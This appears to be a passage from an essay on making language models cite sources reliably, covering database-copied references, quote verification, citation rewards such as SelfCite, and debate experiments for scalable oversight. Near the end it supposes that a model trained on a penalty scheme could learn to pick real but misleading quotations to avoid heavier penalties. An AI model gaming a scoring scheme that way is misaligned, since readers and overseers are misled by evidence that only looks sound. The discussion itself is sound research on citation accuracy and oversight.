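In Szeider's system for computer science references, the model finds the right paper in a database and adds its identifier to a list. A program then copies the reference from the database.

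Szeider also tested a version in which the model searched the same database but wrote out the references itself. This comparison separates the benefit of copying from the benefit of having a good database.

| Result | Web search only | Database, model writes the reference | Database, software copies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Incomplete details | 11.9% | 36.5% | 0.0% |
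| False details | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |

The database alone eliminated false details. Copying mainly stopped the model from leaving out details such as page numbers. Neither did much to stop the model from citing the wrong paper. Szeider did not let the model ask questions in these tests, and letting a user choose from a list of candidate papers would probably prevent some of these errors.

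**Pointing to sentences.** A system can number every sentence in a document and have the model cite only the numbers, which a program then replaces with the matching sentences. As with Anthropic's citation feature, the quotation can't stop mid-sentence, but it can leave out the sentence before. The model can also choose the wrong number. A program can detect a citation of sentence 40 in a two-sentence report, but not a citation of sentence 1 that should have been sentence 2.

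**Checking before output.** If the model writes its own quotations, a program can search the source for each one before showing the answer. When a search fails, the system should return to the source and rewrite the claim, or delete it. Only removing the quotation marks would repeat the Delaware lawyer's false correction.

When there is no source to search, a program can test whether the model's answers are consistent. Agrawal and others, cited by Szeider, asked a model indirect questions about references it had given, such as who wrote them. A model that invented a reference is more likely to give different answers each time. These checks reduced the rate of false references by 20–30%, which still left many. Legal citations also need a check that most other citations don't. A real case, quoted accurately, may no longer be good law because another court has overturned it. Hicks notes that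 lawyers check for this with a service called a citator.

**Searching again.** When a quotation covered only part of a claim in the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, a second search often found fuller evidence. But a system that looks only for support can miss studies that found the opposite. A safer system would also search for evidence against the claim and change the claim if it found any.

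Developers can reward a model for the quality of its citations rather than the number. In 2022, Menick and others at DeepMind used human preferences to train GopherCite, a model that had to give a word-for-word quotation with each answer (*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). Raters found its answers plausible and supported for 80% of one set of factual questions and 67% of a set that needed longer explanations. When the model declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

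More recent methods can generate the reward automatically. According to Szeider, Aly and others raised citation F1, the combined measure of recall and precision, by 34.1 points through training with automatically produced labels. Chuang and others (2025), in *SelfCite*, used the model's own probabilities. Their method removes the cited sentences and measures how likely the model is to give the same answer, then does the same with only the cited sentences left:

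reward = log P(answer | cited sentences only) − log P(answer | everything except the cited sentences)

Suppose a model gives "two days" with a probability of 60% when it has only the cited sentence, and 3% when that sentence is missing. Using natural logarithms, the reward is log(0.60/0.03), or about 3.0. If the model remembers the result from training, it might still give "two days" 50% of the time without the sentence, and the reward falls to about 0.2. This method therefore discourages citing sources the model didn't need, which support checks can't detect. It increased F1 by up to 5.3 points on a benchmark of long documents. But the reward is also low when another passage repeats the same finding, even if the model relied on the one it cited.

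### Verified quotations in AI debates

Several experiments have put models in something like a debate round and used a program to check their evidence. The best known is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and others, 2024). Two models argued for different answers to a question about a story that they could read but the judge could not. A program searched the story for each quotation and marked the quotation as verified or unverified in the transcript.

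Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after reading these debates, and model judges 76%. With neither the story nor a debate, humans scored 60% and models 48%, when guessing would give 50%. The models are now old, but the experiment showed that people can often judge a dispute about a text they haven't read if they can trust the wording of the quotations.

Besides trustworthy quotations, an opposing debater seems to help judges. In an earlier experiment with human debaters, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and others, 2023), judges again saw only arguments and short quotations from a text. They were right 84% of the time when two experts argued against each other, and 74% of the time when a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The judges saw real quotations in both cases, so the opponent seems to account for the difference.

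Later studies mostly support this. Kenton and others (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, found that judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every kind of task they tried. Judges also did better with debate than alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but on other tasks this comparison gave mixed results. Arnesen and others (2024) found that training models to win debates made judges more accurate, while training a lone adviser to be persuasive did not.

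The opponent matters because a string match checks only whether the quoted words appear in the source. "It shortened hospital stays by two days" would get a verified mark, and a judge who couldn't read the trial report might take the mark as confirmation that the drug works for everyone. An opponent could answer with "but only in patients under 60", which would also get a verified mark. Without such an answer, an exact quotation can mislead the reader. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan as evidence.

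Labeling a quotation "verified" is misleading when a program has only found it in a document. "These words appear in the source" would be more accurate. A chatbot's user also has no opponent to supply the missing words, so the chatbot could display the sentences before and after the quotation, much as debaters must be able to produce the neighboring pages. A developer could also add a second model whose only task is to find the sentence in the source that most weakens the claim. The second model might miss the right sentence, but it couldn't invent one because a program would copy the sentence from the source into the answer.

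### An illustrative scoring scheme

The debate penalties can be adapted to score a model's answers in testing or training. The scheme below is only an illustration, and nobody has tested its numbers. Each fully supported claim earns one point, and declining to answer earns zero.

| Failure | Penalty in high school debate | Score in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist, or the quoted words aren't in it | Loss and disqualification | The whole answer is void and scores −10 |
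| The answer presents a view the author rejects as the author's own | Loss | −5 |
| The claim goes beyond the quotation, for example by dropping the age limit | None fixed; the opponent can argue about it | −1 |
| The citation lacks a detail such as the author or page | At the judge's discretion | The claim earns half a point |
| The reader can't open the source | Loss and disqualification, which officials may waive if the debater produces the source within 20 minutes | The claim earns nothing until someone produces the source |

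The last row gives the reader a right to inspect the source. The scheme is more lenient here than the debate rules because a broken link or a blocked page doesn't prove that the model invented anything. It is stricter about small changes to quotations because software can copy the words exactly, though formatting differences wouldn't count as changes.

A void answer has to score below zero, or a model that expected to score nothing would lose nothing by inventing a source. The penalty also makes doubtful citations unattractive. Suppose an answer has already earned ten points, and the model could add an eleventh claim whose source has a probability *f* of being invented. Adding it raises the expected score only if

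11 × (1 − f) − 10 × f > 10

This is true when *f* is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. A model trained on this score should therefore leave out a citation unless it is at least about 95% sure the citation is real. If a void answer scored zero, the threshold for *f* would be 9.1%.

Only failures that can be confirmed without a model judge should void an answer. A judge that wrongly flagged even 1% of sound citations would void most reports with 100 sound ones. A string match can show that quoted words are missing from a document, and a person can confirm that a source doesn't exist. Deciding whether an author rejects a view takes interpretation, so under the scheme, citing an author for a view they reject loses points but doesn't void the answer.

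This restriction also creates the scheme's main weakness. The heaviest penalties apply to the faults that are easiest to prove, and training would teach a model to avoid those first. A model that stopped inventing quotations might learn to choose real ones that mislead, which carry lighter penalties and are harder to detect. Debaters face a similar temptation, but their opponents have read the card. Raising the penalty for misleading excerpts would help only when the judge could recognize them.
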